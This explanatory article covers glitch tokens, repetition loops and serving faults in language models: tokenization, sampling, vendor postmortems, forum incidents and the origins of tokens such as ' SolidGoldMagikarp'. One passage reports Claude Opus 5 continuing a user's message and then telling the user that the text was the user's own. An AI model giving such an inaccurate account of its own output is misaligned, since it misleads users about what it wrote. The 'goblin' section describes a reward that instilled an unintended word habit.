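# Glitch Tokens and Repetition Loops in Large Language Models: Causes, Diagnosis and Repair

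## How a language model reads text and writes a reply

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can fail on an ordinary request when it encounters a glitch token or enters a repetition loop. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, and can be a word, part of a word, a symbol or a few bytes. A glitch token is one that the model mishandles even in simple tasks such as copying it. In a repetition loop, the model keeps producing the same token, sentence or line of reasoning without making progress.

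OpenAI's GPT-5 produced a clear example of the first in 2025. When a user asked it to repeat "ауааԥсыра", the Abkhaz word for "population", it replied with a word that apparently means "people" in Malayalam, a language of southern India. The reply was close in meaning but in the wrong language and script.

In 2026, a user of the coding tool Cursor ran into a repetition loop. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 was partway through a long stretch of reasoning when it wrote the word "are" about a thousand times in a row. The user reported the bug under the title *"are" you chewing my tokens?*. Cursor replied that this was a known issue, which it had already seen with DeepSeek and Codex models, and suggested restarting the run.

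Glitch-token failures often result from how software splits text into tokens and how much the model learned about each one. Repetition loops have more to do with how a model writes. It produces one token at a time, and its own output becomes part of the next input.

### Cutting text into tokens

A language model does arithmetic, so a separate program, the tokenizer, must first turn text into numbers. It uses a fixed list of tokens, called the vocabulary, in which each token has an ID number. The model receives only the IDs. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested ten current and older models in *GlitchPatch*, with vocabularies of 32,000 to 262,000 tokens.

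Most tokenizers get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding (BPE), a data compression method from 1994. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to splitting words. Translation networks at the time typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and could not produce any other word, so they were poorly suited to languages like German, which forms new compounds freely. BPE keeps common words whole and builds rare ones from smaller pieces.

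The method starts from single letters. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and counts again. Sennrich and colleagues illustrate their code with a tiny text in which "low" occurs five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. They also attach an end-of-word mark to each word. Without that mark, the first four merges are as follows.

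| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | The four words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | l o w, l o w e r, n e w e s t, w i d e s t |
| 1 | e + s | 9 | l o w, l o w e r, n e w es t, w i d es t |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | l o w, l o w e r, n e w est, w i d est |
| 3 | l + o | 7 | lo w, lo w e r, n e w est, w i d est |
| 4 | lo + w | 7 | low, low e r, n e w est, w i d est |

The pair "e + s" scores nine because "newest" contributes six and "widest" three. The pair "s + t" also scores nine, but the code breaks ties by taking the pair it found first. The vocabulary now holds the ten original letters plus four merged symbols, fourteen tokens in all. The developer has to choose only the number of merges.

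To encode new text, the tokenizer applies the merges in the order it learned them. "Lowest" does not occur in the tiny text, but the merges turn "l o w e s t" into "l o w es t", then "l o w est", "lo w est" and finally "low est". These two tokens are both already in its vocabulary. The same text always produces the same tokens.

After the second merge, no word in the text contains "es" as a separate symbol, but "es" stays in the vocabulary. Sennrich and colleagues noticed this with "safeguar", which had been merged into "safeguard" everywhere it occurred. They found no such symbols in their test data and mentioned the issue in a footnote. In today's large models, these leftover fragments are one source of glitch tokens.

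Developers run BPE on a body of text to produce the merge rules, freeze them, and only then train the model that will use them. According to *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024), this text is normally a smaller dataset than the model's training data and ideally resembles it. The two may differ, for example when a model reuses an older tokenizer, as the independent models GPT-J and Phi-2 both did with GPT-2's. The procedure doesn't guarantee that every token in the vocabulary will appear in the training data, and some hardly do. The best known of these is " SolidGoldMagikarp".

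The person typing can't see any of this. Tang and colleagues give a model two spellings that differ by one space. For "fort awesome", the model gives the relevant answer, describing an icon library. For "fortawesome", which it receives as a glitch token, it describes a game about building forts.

### From a token to a list of scores

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the sizes for gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. Suppose the token "low" occurs in a prompt to this model.

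The ID of the token "low" picks out one row in a table. The table has 201,088 rows, one per token, and each row is a list of 2,880 numbers called the token's embedding. Training sets these numbers, about 579 million in the whole table. The row for "low" does not spell out the letters l, o and w. The model can learn a token's spelling only from text in which the token or its spelling appeared, which is why researchers use spelling as well as copying to test for glitch tokens.

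The hidden state is a list of 2,880 numbers that represents this position in the text, and it starts as the embedding. Each of the model's 36 layers has an attention part followed by a feed-forward part. Each part computes a list of the same length and adds it to the hidden state. The final hidden state is therefore the original embedding plus the 72 lists that the layers computed.

Attention is how information gets from one position to another. An attention head is a small unit that does one such transfer, and each layer of gpt-oss-120b has 64 of them. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, write out the standard calculation. The head multiplies the hidden state at each position by three learned matrices, which gives a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. For the position *i* that is receiving information, the weight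 on position *j* is

weight(*i*, *j*) = softmax over *j* of ( *qᵢ* · *kⱼ* / √*d* )

where *d* is the length of the query (64 in gpt-oss-120b, so the head divides each score by 8). The head then adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight, and one more matrix turns the sum into something that fits the hidden state. Only the current position and earlier ones take part, because the model has to predict what comes next without seeing it. Word order enters through a rotation of queries and keys that depends on position. The values get no such rotation.

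Softmax, explained below, makes the attention weights positive and makes them sum to one, so an ordinary head has to put its attention somewhere even when no earlier token is useful. Models tend to put the surplus on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. The gpt-oss models have an extra learned term in the softmax denominator that lets a head attend to nothing, but many models don't have this option.

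The feed-forward part works on each position separately, and its basic unit is the neuron. In Llama 2, the model that Yona and colleagues mostly study, a neuron compares the hidden state with two learned lists of weights to produce a single number, its activation. It multiplies a third learned list, its output weights, by that number and adds the result to the hidden state. A neuron can therefore change the hidden state only along one fixed line, but the change can be very large. The gpt-oss models divide their neurons into blocks, 128 per layer in the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and a small router selects four blocks for each token. As a result, gpt-oss-120b uses only about 5.1 billion of its 116.8 billion learned numbers for each token.

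After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from the hidden state at the end of the text. It uses a second table, the output embeddings, which also has one row per token. The model multiplies the final hidden state with each row, number by number, and adds up the products. The sum is that token's score, called its logit, and gpt-oss-120b computes 201,088 logits at every step. Some models use the same table for input and output. Land and Bartolo search for badly learned tokens differently in these models than in models with separate tables, because training leaves different traces in each design.

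### Choosing the next token

Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. With *u* for a logit and *T* for the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can change, the probability of token *i* is

*pᵢ* = exp(*uᵢ* / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*uⱼ* / *T*)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A University of Washington lecture on language models uses the opening "The city of Paris is", which can go on sensibly with "the capital of France" or "known for its stunning architecture", and senselessly with "accordion Tuesday gravel". Suppose only three tokens were available, "the", "known" and "accordion", with logits of 2, 1 and 0.

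| Next token | Logit | *T* = 1 | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% | 100% |
| known | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% | 0% |
| accordion | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% | 0% |

At temperature 1, "the" is 2.7 times as likely as "known". Halving the temperature squares that ratio, to 7.4. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding. At any higher temperature, the software draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so each draw could produce "accordion".

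That chance matters more in a real model than in the toy example, because a real vocabulary has a tail of many thousands of unlikely tokens whose small probabilities add up. Lowering the temperature reduces their combined probability, but according to work cited in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), it also makes the text less diverse.

### One token at a time

All this work produces a single token, so the model has to repeat it for each token in a sentence. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives the example of a model continuing the text "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, ahead of "the" at 0.33. The software picks "all" and appends it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities for the next token, giving "the" 0.77. This continues until the software picks a token that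 marks the end of the reply or reaches a length limit.

The model bases each prediction on all the text so far, both the user's words and the tokens it has already written, and the procedure never goes back to delete a bad token. If an odd token makes the same token more likely to come next, a second copy adds to the effect of the first, and the model may never produce the end marker. In *Kimi K2.6 Enters Infinite Repetition Loop*, a user on Nvidia's developer forum reported that a model sometimes got stuck on "!" in the middle of its reasoning and wrote nothing else until its 256,000-token context was full. This kind of feedback loop could be the cause, but so could a fault in the software running the model, and the output alone is not enough to tell which.

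The user's messages can add to the same feedback. In the Cursor forum thread *Repeated-response failure in Cursor assistant conversation*, a user had exchanged 33 messages with a model that kept giving the same response. The company replied that complaining about the repetition can reinforce it. This explanation comes from a support reply, not an experiment, but it is consistent with how the model works, since each complaint adds more text about the repetition to the input.

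The loop described here runs through the text, outside the network. Within one step, the signal passes through the layers once, in order. Whether anything recursive happens inside the model is a separate question. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, a prompt changes the context and the activations but not the model's weights. A repetition loop that exists only in the context can therefore disappear with a fresh start. This is why Cursor's advice to stop and rerun makes sense, at least when the temperature is above zero and the second run can take another path. With greedy decoding, the same input should lead back into the same loop. If a token's problem is in the weights, it will still be there in the next conversation.

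### Where the weights come from

Pretraining sets most of the weights by having the model predict the next token across a vast body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as requests paired with good responses. Reinforcement learning has the model write its own attempts and adjusts the weights to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI pretrained the gpt-oss models on trillions of tokens, then used reinforcement learning to teach them to work through problems in a long chain of thought before answering, which makes them reasoning models.

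Later training stages do not always hide the effects of pretraining. A 2026 forum post, *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, describes a user sending Claude Opus 5 only the words "see the below" and a dash. The model wrote text that seemed to complete the user's message, and when the user asked about it, the model replied that the text had come from the user. The post explains this as Claude acting like a base model (one with only pretraining) and continuing an unfinished document. This is an outsider's guess, but a reasonable one, because pretraining rewards continuing documents.

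The tokenizer does not change during training. OpenAI used the same one at every stage for gpt-oss, so a token that rarely appeared in the pretraining data is still in the released model's vocabulary.

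## Working out what kind of breakdown has occurred

A reply of only exclamation marks can come from a token the model never learned, from a loop in which repeated text makes further repetition more likely, or from a serving fault, which is an error in the software or hardware that runs the model. The remedies differ, since retraining can help with a badly learned token but won't fix a serving fault.

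To find the cause, it helps to change one thing at a time and see whether the failure goes away. The procedure below is based on how models work and on the incidents described later, and is not an established protocol.

### Four changes to try

Before changing anything, the user should save the exact prompt, the settings, the name of the host and the time. In *Kimi2 Repeating Same Token in Output*, a thread on the hosting company Groq's forum, a user wrote that the Kimi K2 model had worked well for a week and then begun filling whole replies with one token, taking about 60 seconds per reply instead of 10. The person who answered could not reproduce the problem and had to ask for the prompt.

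The user should also run the unchanged request several times. If it fails one time in three, two reruns will both succeed 44% of the time even if nothing has been repaired. It takes eight successful runs to bring that chance below 5%.

The simplest change to try is altering the suspect string by one character or one space, so that the tokenizer turns it into different tokens. If the altered string works and the original keeps failing in unrelated requests, the token is probably at fault. Asking the model to repeat the string is another quick check. Willison, in *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, describes how " Nameeee", with its leading space, came back as an emoji or a mathematical expression. A single success after an edit is weaker evidence, since any edit changes the model's calculation from that point on and can avoid a loop or a numerical error by luck.

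A fresh conversation removes the earlier text, but it may also reach a different server, so either change could be why the failure stops. Pasting the old conversation into the new one helps show which one it was. If the failure returns, the old text is probably causing it. Some requests, such as asking for the seahorse emoji (which does not exist), can trigger circular self-correction in one fresh conversation after another.

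Raising the temperature gives the model more chances to leave a loop, but it cannot make up for a token that was missing from training. Setting the temperature to zero helps with diagnosis because the same request should then produce nearly the same reply each time. Rounding differences can still change a close choice between two words on a healthy server, but replies that switch between sense and gibberish are a stronger sign of a server fault.

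Finally, the user can run the same model on another host with the same settings. One user reported doing this in *Gibberish output from NVFP4 quantized Ministral on VLLM*, a 2026 forum post, after quantizing the model Ministral (storing its weights in fewer bits to save memory). The quantized model wrote coherent replies in the software library Transformers but only gibberish in vLLM, a program for serving models. Because the weights were the same both times, this post is better evidence of a serving fault than a long thread of complaints.

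| Change | Outcome | Cause it points to | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alter the string by one character or space | The failure stops, but the original string still fails in unrelated requests | A glitch token | The edit may have avoided a loop or numerical error by luck |
| Start a fresh conversation | The failure stops, then returns with the old text | Repetition feeding on itself through the text | Long text can also trigger a serving fault |
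| Start a fresh conversation | The failure stops and does not return with the old text | A serving fault, or chance | The first failure may have been a rare random draw |
| Raise the temperature | The repetition stops or starts later | Repetition feeding on itself through the text | A serving fault may have started the loop |
| Set the temperature to zero and repeat | Some replies make sense and others are gibberish | A serving fault | Small rounding differences are normal |
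| Use another host | Only one host fails | A serving fault | Hosts may use different settings or hidden instructions |
| Use another host | Every host fails | The weights or the text | Hosts may share the same faulty software or files |

Causes can also combine. A server error may produce the first wrong token, after which the model's own output keeps the repetition going.

### Serving faults at OpenAI and Anthropic

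On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began answering ordinary questions with nonsense. OpenAI blamed a bug introduced that day by an optimisation, in *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024). The model's inference kernels, the small programs that do its arithmetic on graphics chips (GPUs), gave incorrect results in certain GPU configurations. OpenAI wrote that the model "chose slightly wrong numbers", which stood for tokens that made no sense together.

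A slightly wrong token ID can produce a completely unrelated word, because neighbouring IDs can stand for unrelated tokens. OpenAI's explanation does not specify whether the error was in the IDs or in the scores used to choose them, which kernel was involved, or how many users were affected. According to its status log, OpenAI identified the issue seven minutes after announcing an investigation and was monitoring a fix 72 minutes later. ChatGPT was back to normal about seven and a half hours after the first notice.

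Anthropic took weeks to diagnose three overlapping faults that degraded Claude's replies in August and September 2025. Its report, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), gives far more detail than OpenAI's account.

On 5 August, a routing error began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming version with a one-million-token context. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people using the coding tool Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The routing was also "sticky", so follow-ups to a misrouted request tended to go to the same wrong server.

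The other two faults interfered with the choice of tokens. On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a misconfiguration to its servers running on TPUs, Google's AI chips. A performance optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. An English reply might contain the Thai greeting "สวัสดี", and code might contain obvious syntax errors. A user could mistake this for a glitch token, but the model's knowledge of the Thai word was not the cause. Anthropic rolled the change back on 2 September.

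The third fault could remove the most probable token. Anthropic's software uses top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and then draws one of them at random. This requires sorting probabilities that are spread over many chips.

In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. The model computed probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit number format, but the compiler (the program that translates code into instructions for the chip) had moved some operations to 32 bits for speed. As a result, two steps that should have agreed on the most probable token could disagree, and that token was sometimes lost. In an invented example, if "the" has a probability of 0.4010 and "known" has 0.4004, "the" leads in 32 bits, but the two tie in bf16 because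 both round to about 0.4004.

Anthropic added a workaround, then removed it in late August 2025 as part of a rewrite that it believed had fixed the root cause. Removing the workaround exposed another bug that it had been hiding. The software used an approximate search to find the most probable tokens quickly. This search was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens, but with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together), it sometimes returned completely wrong results.

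In the earlier example, "the", "known" and "accordion" had probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Without the top token, "the", the other two probabilities scale up to total 100%, and the chance of the senseless "accordion" triples to 27%.

Engineers found this bug hard to diagnose because it appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated factors, such as which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The code gave correct results when run on ordinary processors (CPUs), a comparison much like changing hosts. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 traffic, though the company could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4. It replaced the approximate search with an exact one and accepted a small loss of speed.

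### Faults in the cache and the template

Anthropic's sampling bugs acted after the model had computed its probabilities. Serving software can also corrupt the data the model uses to compute them. To avoid repeating work, the software stores the attention keys and values for earlier tokens in the KV cache. Some hosts quantize this cache to save memory.

In *FP8, KV Cache Quantization, and the "!!!!" Bug*, the developer viplismism (2026) traced a model's output of nothing but exclamation marks to an 8-bit cache in vLLM. The symbol may appear in such failures because vocabularies built like GPT-2's list "!" first, as token 0, and software with no valid scores to compare can return position 0. A long run of "!" is therefore a reason to suspect an arithmetic fault, although a model can also get stuck on "!" for other reasons.

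While AI21 Labs, an Israeli AI company, was training its Jamba Reasoning 3B model, the model occasionally wrote gibberish and gave it high probability. Gardin, in *One token to corrupt them all*, linked this to how vLLM classified new requests when memory was short, which led to corrupted stored data. Because the model calculated its probabilities from the corrupted data, engineers could not recognise this serving fault by looking for improbable tokens.

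The input can also go wrong. A chat template is the code that turns a conversation into the single text a model reads. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a developer investigating Kimi K2's failures to use tools found that the template mishandled messages whose content came as a list instead of plain text. vLLM also failed to read some tool calls that the model had written correctly. The Kimi team fixed the template without changing the weights. When comparing two hosts, it therefore helps to check that both give the model the same text.

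### Why users' reports conflict

Anthropic had been receiving complaints since early August 2025 but found them hard to distinguish from normal feedback. Because of the sticky routing, some users repeatedly got bad replies while others noticed nothing, so conflicting reports about the same model could both be true. Each bug also had different symptoms on different platforms. At its peak, misrouting affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own platform but 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service, and the two token-selection bugs did not affect outside platforms.

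Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

Users have even less information, because they can't see which server answered, what number format it used or whether the host changed its software overnight. People rarely post about normal replies, so a thread full of complaints doesn't show how often the model fails. Many posters also change the wording, settings and time of day all at once, then credit whichever change they had in mind.

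The reports are still useful. Complaints about Opus 3 matched the pattern of the top-token bug, and on 12 September Anthropic rolled back the faulty code for that model and added Opus 3 to the affected models in its status log, *Model output quality* (2025). A forum post is good evidence that a failure happened, and better evidence if it gives the exact prompt and counts successes as well as failures, or compares two hosts. The poster's theory of the cause deserves little weight if the poster has no access to the software.

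### Grok's word salad

On 19 August 2026, users of Grok Lite, a version of xAI's chatbot, began reporting replies containing strings of unrelated words. According to Gizmodo's *Grok Is Having a Hard Time*, one user who asked for a PDF received a reply beginning "match it without and your they and two for planets". Another found that Grok's source links led to sites about reinforcement learning research.

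The public explanation was a short post that called the output a "rare temporary generation glitch", pointed to a status page that listed no incidents, and advised users to start a fresh chat. The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) treats the post as a company statement. Gizmodo attributes it to the official Grok account and warns against asking a chatbot why it is malfunctioning. If the chatbot wrote the post, as Gizmodo implies, the post is not evidence of what caused the output.

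TecnoAndroid's *Grok impazzisce sul web*, an Italian report, describes replies that began sensibly and then became incoherent. It says that the mobile apps seemed unaffected, that reloading or opening a new conversation fixed the problem for most people, and that complaints faded by Friday. The American Bazaar, however, says some users still got gibberish after a refresh, and that there were no similar reports from Grok accounts on X. TechCrunch could not reproduce the failure.

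A serving fault seems the most likely explanation, since the problem began suddenly, affected only one part of the service and ended within days. The output also resembles ChatGPT's in 2024. But Grok Lite may have used a different model from the unaffected services, and if so, comparing them would reveal little about the software. xAI gave no technical details, so the faulty component and the number of affected users remain unknown.

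### Kimi's exclamation marks and DeepSeek's "极"

Kimi K2.6 failed on Nvidia's hosting service by writing "!" until its context was full. This failure is a good test of the procedure because users tried nearly every change in it, with conflicting results. In *Kimi K2.6 Enters Infinite Repetition Loop*, one user found that the prompt "Well can you tell me how openAI's chatgpt works" set off the exclamation marks, and writing "OpenAI's" with a capital O stopped them.

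The capital letter probably changed the calculation just enough to avoid the failure. By itself, that result looks like a glitch token, but a single bad token in "openAI's" cannot explain the other failures. The first poster's failure came partway through an answer about installing software on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer, and another poster said the model failed about one time in three when asked to think.

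Raising the temperature seemed to delay the exclamation marks but not prevent them. Users also tried a frequency penalty, which lowers a token's logit each time the token appears in the reply. One user reported coherent replies in two of five runs at a penalty of 0.2, three of five at 0.3 and four of five at 0.4. Chance could easily produce that trend in so few runs, and the first poster could not repeat the success.

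In the same user's before-and-after example, the reasoning went straight from "The" to exclamation marks without the penalty, but continued normally with "The user is asking" when the penalty was set to 1.1. The penalty cannot explain why the model chose "user" over the first "!", because the reply did not yet contain an exclamation mark to penalise. Either the run succeeded by luck, or the setting sent the request through different code on the server.

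Changing the host did not clearly identify the cause either. A user who moved to Ollama's cloud service got a long run of "S" instead of "!", so the fault is less likely to be confined to Nvidia's service, unless the two hosts shared faulty software or files. However, posters also complained of strange letters from DeepSeek V4 Pro on Nvidia's service, which suggests a problem with the host. In a separate thread, *The Kimi K2.6 Model Often Produces Gibberish*, a user wrote that garbled replies were frequent but had never occurred when the prompt included an image.

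The best guess is that a serving fault produced the first wrong token and the model's own output, fed back as input, kept the breakdown going. Testing this would require running the original weights at full precision with the same prompts, and none of the posters did so.

DeepSeek's stray character is harder to attribute to a server. In September 2025, a user of the coding tool Cursor wrote in *Deepseek3.1 bugs* that DeepSeek-V3.1 often put the Chinese character "极", meaning "extreme", into file paths when it edited code. One wrong character in a path can send a program to a file that does not exist.

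The character "极" had also turned up in an earlier DeepSeek model. *Glitch Token Issue in DeepSeek-R1-0528-AWQ*, a post by alexchenyu, reports it appearing in the middle of English text when prompts ran beyond about 50,000 tokens. The user was running a quantized copy and blamed a mismatch between the quantization and the tokenizer, but this remains a guess because the post includes no comparison with the original model. Calling "极" a glitch token is also questionable. It is a common Chinese character, and the model reportedly wrote it in the wrong place but showed no sign of being unable to copy or understand it.

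The user in the Cursor thread wrote that the next release, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, fixed the problem. On the download page, DeepSeek says the release reduces mixed Chinese and English and "occasional abnormal characters", but doesn't mention "极" or give a cause. If new weights reduced the errors, the old weights were probably at least partly responsible. The same character appeared in two models, which also fits this explanation, though quantization may have made it more frequent in the R1 copy.

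### A word habit that came from training

Some odd outputs are still coherent. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared as metaphors in sentences that made sense, so a user who saw a single "little goblin" had no reason to report a fault. The habit became visible only in counts over many replies.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times the rate per response elsewhere. OpenAI then compared outputs for the same tasks during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin".

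The habit also spread to replies without the Nerdy prompt, where mentions grew by nearly the same proportion during training. According to OpenAI, some of the model's outputs went back into its fine-tuning data, so a rewarded word became more common with each round. This is also feedback, but it works through the weights over months of training, so starting a new conversation does not remove the habit.

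The evidence that the reward started the habit is strong, but the evidence for how the habit spread is more circumstantial, because OpenAI describes no experiment in which it trained the same model without the reward. It found many examples containing both words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, along with other overused creatures such as raccoons, trolls and pigeons. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool Codex not to mention goblins.

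## Why some tokens are never properly learned

Most glitch tokens are under-trained, meaning they are in the vocabulary but appeared rarely or never in the text the model learned from. In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) describe finding the best-known ones by accident in January 2023. They were looking for prompts that lead a model to a chosen reply, and their method relied on related tokens having similar embeddings.

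Rumbelow and Watkins used k-means clustering to group the token embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J. This method puts each embedding into the group whose average, or centroid, is nearest, then recomputes the averages and repeats. Most of the groups made sense. But when they looked up the token nearest to each centroid, they kept getting the same few strings, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". These strings were unrelated to the group's meaning and usually weren't in the group.

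Many glitch tokens lay close to the centroid of the whole vocabulary. In GPT-J, " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 0.063 from this centre, while the average token is 1.003 away. A token near the centre can be closer to the centroid of a group of tokens than the group's own members are. Suppose the members are all 1 unit from the overall centre and the group's centroid is 0.5 from it. The members are then typically √(1 − 0.5²), or about 0.87, from the group's centroid, while a token at the overall centre is only 0.5 away.

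Glitch tokens do not lie close to the centre in every model, however. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) reports the same pattern in the smallest GPT-2 model, but in the largest, GPT2-xl, glitch tokens tend to be as far from the centre as possible.

### What the models replied

Web searches explained little, so Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT about " SolidGoldMagikarp", which it treated as "distribute". They then wrote twelve versions of a request to repeat a string, ran them at temperature zero on a GPT-3 model tuned to follow instructions, and got several kinds of reply.

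| Kind of reply | Token in the request | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Another word | " DevOnline" | "dog" |
| Another glitch token | "EStreamFrame" | "SpaceEngineers" |
| Evasion | Various | "I can't hear you." |
| Insult | "StreamerBot" | "You're a jerk." |
| Wrong spelling | "oreAndOnline" | "N-E-S-T-A-R-D" |
| Unrelated text | " guiActiveUn" | "You are a banana." |

The same request could also get different replies, even at temperature zero. "StreamerBot" produced the insult on one run and "I don't know what you're talking about" on another. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that no next token was clearly the most probable, so rounding errors determined the choice. A commenter on the original post had seen OpenAI's probabilities vary by about 1% even on ordinary prompts. If the guess is right, the glitch tokens only made an existing variation easier to see.

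The strings' strange appearance alone does not explain the failures. In a follow-up test, Rumbelow and Watkins showed three models three examples of a string followed by its copy, then asked them to copy a new string.

| Model | 85 glitch tokens | 100 English words | 100 nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 21% | 82% | 89% |
| GPT2-xl | 51% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-J | 20% | 100% | 100% |

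A model can repeat a nonsense string by copying its short, familiar tokens one by one, but a glitch token is a single unfamiliar unit. Vice's *ChatGPT Can Be Broken by Entering These Strange Words* reports the same contrast in ChatGPT, which repeated "TheNitroFan" without trouble but turned "TheNitromeFan" into "182".

To find more cases, Rumbelow and Watkins had the GPT-3 model repeat all 50,257 tokens. It failed on a few thousand, and a second round with ChatGPT reduced these to 374. They classed about 133 as "truly weird" and the other 241 as "merely confused". The second group is mostly word endings that rarely stand alone, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website". The division is a matter of judgement, and the first group later grew to 141.

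### Where the strings came from

Several of the strings are Reddit usernames. SolidGoldMagikarp, TheNitromeFan and others belonged to r/counting, a forum whose members try to count to infinity, one number per post. They had nearly reached five million after almost a decade. Watkins told Vice that six of the tokens were names from the top ten of the forum's hall of fame. Willison reports in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* that one member, davidjl123, had written 163,477 posts there.

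This suggests how a string can be frequent in the tokenizer's data but rare in the model's. A name attached to 163,477 posts is easily common enough to get its own token. When developers then prepare the training data, they have good reason to discard posts that contain only a number. This removes the name from the data, but its token stays in the vocabulary. Rumbelow gave Vice the same general explanation, saying that OpenAI built the tokenizer from raw web data and trained the model on more carefully chosen text.

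Other tokens have similarly narrow origins. Commenters on the original post traced " guiIcon" and " externalToEVAOnly" to modifications of the game Kerbal Space Program, and "aterasu" to a character called Amaterasu in the mobile game Puzzle & Dragons. "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" looks like a label from the software behind an online shop. TPPStreamerBot, according to its creator, was a program that automatically reposted a streamer's chat messages to a live feed on Reddit.

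A single website or document can be enough to create a token, because the merge counts don't depend on how many sources a string comes from. GPT-2's vocabulary has tokens for "ÃÂ" repeated 1, 2, 4, 8 and more times, each longer one made by joining two copies of the one before. In *Glitch Token Catalog*, Lao Mein searched a public recreation of GPT-2's training data and traced the longest versions to one site, whose damaged old comments contained more than 600,000 of these letters.

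The developers of StarCoder2, a family of coding models, published their tokenizer's data, so Land and Bartolo could check this directly. They found that one list of solutions to a Wordle game, sorted by dialect, had produced tokens such as "Ostschwizertütsch", a Swiss German dialect, and that a single document about long variable names in Java had produced several others. They suggest limiting how much any one document can add to a pair's count.

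### Fragments, unused bytes and reserved tokens

A token can miss out on training even when the two datasets match perfectly. Examples include leftover fragments such as "safeguar" and " TheNitrome" (from " TheNitromeFan").

Token IDs follow the order of the merges. " TheNitrome" is number 42,089 and " TheNitromeFan" is 42,090. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, also by Lao Mein, points out that such a small gap means the fragment hardly ever occurred without its ending. "oreAndOnline", "InstoreAndOnline" and "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" also have consecutive numbers.

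The gap can also be large, as with " practition", which is token number 17,629, while " practitioners" is 24,068 and " practitioner" is 32,110. Once both longer tokens existed, the tokenizer rarely used the fragment. Lao Mein found it in only 13 of the 20,610 files in the recreated dataset, mostly in misspellings such as "practitioneers" and in words broken across lines.

Some single-byte tokens are also never properly learned. UTF-8, the standard encoding for text, stores each character as one to four bytes. A byte has 256 possible values, but UTF-8 uses only 243 of them. Many tokenizers have a token for every value, so 13 of these tokens, including those for 245 to 255, cannot occur in valid text. The vocabularies of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral also contain byte tokens for ordinary English characters. The tokenizers never use them because each of those characters already has a regular token.

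Developers also add some unused tokens on purpose, either as padding or for later fine-tuning. The tokens reserved for fine-tuning let developers give a model new functions without changing its tokenizer. AI21 Labs' Jamba has 1,542 untrained special tokens. GPT-J has 143 dummy tokens, which bring its vocabulary to 50,400, a number that divides more conveniently.

Other additions are less deliberate. Land and Bartolo found more than 1,400 manually added emoji tokens in Cohere's Command R models that the tokenizer cannot produce from any text. Conversely, some markers that should be untrained appeared in the training data, probably because programming guides print them as plain text.

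### What training does to an unseen token

Each training step computes a gradient, which gives the direction to change each weight to make the correct next token more likely. A token's input embedding affects the model's prediction only if the token is in the input. If the token never appears there during training, the gradient for its input embedding is always zero.

The embedding can still change through weight decay, a common technique that shrinks weights slightly at every step to keep them small. If each step removes a fraction *δ*, the embedding's size after *n* steps is

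size after *n* steps = starting size × (1 − *δ*)ⁿ ≈ starting size × exp(−*δn*)

With a shrinkage of 0.00001 per step, *δn* is 2 after 200,000 steps, and the embedding keeps exp(−2), or about 13.5%, of its starting size. After 400,000 steps, it would keep only 1.8%. The embedding still points in its random starting direction, which carries no information about the string.

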